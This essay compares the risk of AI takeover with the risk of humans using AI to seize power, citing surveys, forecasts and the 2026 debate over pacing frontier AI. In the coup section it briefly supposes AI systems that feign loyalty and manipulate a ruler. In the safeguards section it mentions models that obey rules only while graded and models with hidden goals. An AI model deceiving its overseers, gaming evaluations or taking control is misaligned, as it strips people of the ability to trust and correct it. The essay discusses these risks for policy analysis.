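In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why people disagree about existential risk from AI. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and what causes what, and rarely over current facts. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but the results suggest that better information about today's AI would settle only part of the argument.

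More discussion may not settle disagreements about these risks. The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together for weeks of discussion in 2023. By the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, while the typical sceptic put it at about 0.1%.

The largest survey to touch on both dangers is also from 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about the future of their field. About 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. This figure measures concern rather than probability, so we can't use it to judge whether tyranny is more likely than AI takeover.

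The same survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among researchers asked about this happening because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Researchers were randomly assigned to the two questions, so the wording most likely led them to think of different things.

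In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have been the cause. The scenarios included misaligned superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario came close to dominating, and the 75 people who replied disagreed widely. In 2020, Toby Ord had put more weight on unaligned AI. He gave it a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and gave one in 50 to a mixed group of other human-made risks, which would have to include a lasting dictatorship.

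All these estimates are weak evidence. Nobody has a track record of predicting events that have never happened, and people who expect a disaster from AI are more likely to study it. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 200, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking in the example above.

### How each danger feeds the other

Political disorder could make misaligned AI more dangerous by weakening the institutions meant to catch it. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that safe models and working institutions depend on each other, because somebody has to decide what counts as safe and hold developers to it. They describe how a million polite, legitimate comments, submitted with the help of AI, could leave a public agency unable to do its job.

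Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control.

They warn that nobody can measure the two quantities on a common scale. The formula is still a useful reminder that the gap can widen even when AI doesn't advance, if a crisis reduces a government's capacity for control. But this part of the argument is theoretical, since researchers haven't yet measured whether unstable countries supervise AI less carefully.

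People plotting a coup with AI would deliberately limit oversight of the systems they used, because most people would try to stop them. They would then be giving soldiers' and officials' work to systems that hardly anyone was checking. If those systems were only pretending to be loyal, they might go on obeying the new ruler for years while he believed he was in charge, because one isolated man would be easier to manipulate or replace than a democracy with courts, newspapers and rival agencies.

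It is hard to say whether such a case would be a human seizure of power or an AI takeover. The simple model adds the two risks together, so it would count the case twice.

Fear of one danger can increase the other. A president could cite the threat of misaligned AI as a reason to take personal control of the leading companies. Politicians who fear that their opponents will use AI to seize power might put their allies in charge of it first.

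### Whether human or AI rule would be worse

The comparison also depends on how bad each outcome would be. A misaligned AI might have no use for people, and could kill them all in pursuit of something no human would value. A dictator would presumably want some other people alive, and would share at least some of their pleasures and attachments. His successors might also be kinder, as in Spain after Franco.

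But people who seize power by force are unusually ruthless, and a human ruler can hold grudges or enjoy cruelty, which an indifferent machine would not. Developers also try to train AI systems to be decent, and some of that training might survive in a system that took over. Davidson has argued that rule by one person might be worse than rule by AI for such reasons.

If a permanent human dictatorship would be much less bad than an AI takeover, then, uncomfortably, a dictator who ended the race to build AI might look like the lesser evil. Suppose a takeover would destroy all the value of humanity's future and a dictatorship would destroy a tenth of it. If the chance of a takeover were otherwise above 10%, a dictator who removed that risk would reduce the expected loss.

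There are several reasons to reject this. A coup in one country might not end the race with others, and could make it more reckless. The coup would also raise the chance of an AI takeover. If a coup left its human leader truly in control, that would suggest AI was easier to align than people had feared, so the takeover used to justify the coup might never have happened. The figure of a tenth is only a guess about what an all-powerful ruler would do.

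### Safeguards that help with both

Some legal scholars, including Cullen O'Keefe, have proposed building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their operators order them to. An army of such agents would not join a coup, and one of them would not hack a stranger's computer to finish its task. But the experiment on reward-seeking suggests that a model might obey the law only while it expects to be graded. A leader could also change the law first, as Hitler did with the Enabling Act, so that their orders were technically legal.

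Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raise the further problem that a government that buys AI with built-in rules transfers some authority from elected officials to the company that wrote them. The safeguards against the two dangers are also in tension, because people need to be able to correct an AI system or switch it off to guard against misalignment, but the system has to refuse some people to guard against a usurper. One partial answer is to let the system accept changes to its basic rules only when several independent people approve them.

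Audits are less controversial, because many tests could reveal a hidden goal whether an engineer planted it or it arose by accident in training. Audits work only if the auditors don't depend on the person they might have to expose, and if their methods don't rely on the model's good behaviour during a test.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies, and keeping access to the best AI open to many parties. No single leader could then seize everything at once. Systems from different developers would also be less likely to share a hidden flaw.

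Income support, by contrast, reduces both dangers only by making upheaval less likely. If it halved the extra instability in the earlier example, from 20 points to 10, it would lower the chance of permanent tyranny by 0.1 points and the chance of AI takeover by 0.2 points. These reductions are small, though income support would be worth having for other reasons. But it might leave people dependent on a government that could threaten to stop paying them.

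### Safeguards that conflict

Other measures reduce one danger while increasing the other.

| Measure | Effect on misalignment | Effect on seizures of power |
|---|---|---|
| A single national AI project | Ends the race between companies, which gives researchers more time for safety | Creates one organisation that a president or an insider could capture |
| Emergency powers over AI | Let officials shut down a dangerous system within hours | Give a leader a way around courts and parliament |
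| Letting anyone download the best models | Makes it impossible to recall a model that turns out to be dangerous | Stops a small group from having the only powerful AI |

Careful design can reduce some of these conflicts. A law could let officials shut down AI systems in an emergency but not put them to new uses, and could make each shutdown order expire within days unless parliament renewed it. A developer could let courts, opposition parties and rival companies use a powerful model hosted on the developer's computers, without letting anyone download it. That would spread the benefits while still letting the developer withdraw the model.

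A single national project is harder to make safe because its main advantage, letting one authority decide how fast to go, also creates the power a usurper would want.

### The argument over slowing down

The same conflict runs through the current debate about pacing, which means slowing the development of AI so that safety research can keep up. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation:

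- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
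- The government could block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Anthropic will begin with its own 14-day wait.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that other companies called for limits on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want a shared cap on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, which companies could raise only after proving their safeguards. They warn that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, people could lose power even if nobody seized it and no AI system was misaligned.

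Several critics think Amodei's plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to make time for one.

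Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should stay liable for harm they cause, but he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

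Other critics worry about who would gain power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies can afford to comply. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports a similar fear that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies. Those companies have also asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate, which Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but doubts that an industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning.

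These objections directly concern the danger of a seizure of power. A delay of a few months would give researchers more time to test each model, but it would do little to calm a country, since legislatures often take years to pass a major law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Delays of the length he proposes would therefore reduce the risk of misalignment more than the risk of upheaval. Lifland's delay of many years could help with both, but governments would have to hold strong powers over AI throughout.

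Caution about releasing AI models can also give a few people exclusive access to the most powerful ones. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most capable internal models can no longer be released safely. Keeping such a model inside the company protects the public from misuse, but exclusive access is one of the conditions that Forethought thinks could make a coup possible.

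Amodei's independent evaluators could help here if their job included checking who was using the internal models and for what purpose. They would also need to answer to more than one authority, since the person they had to report might be the head of the company or the president.
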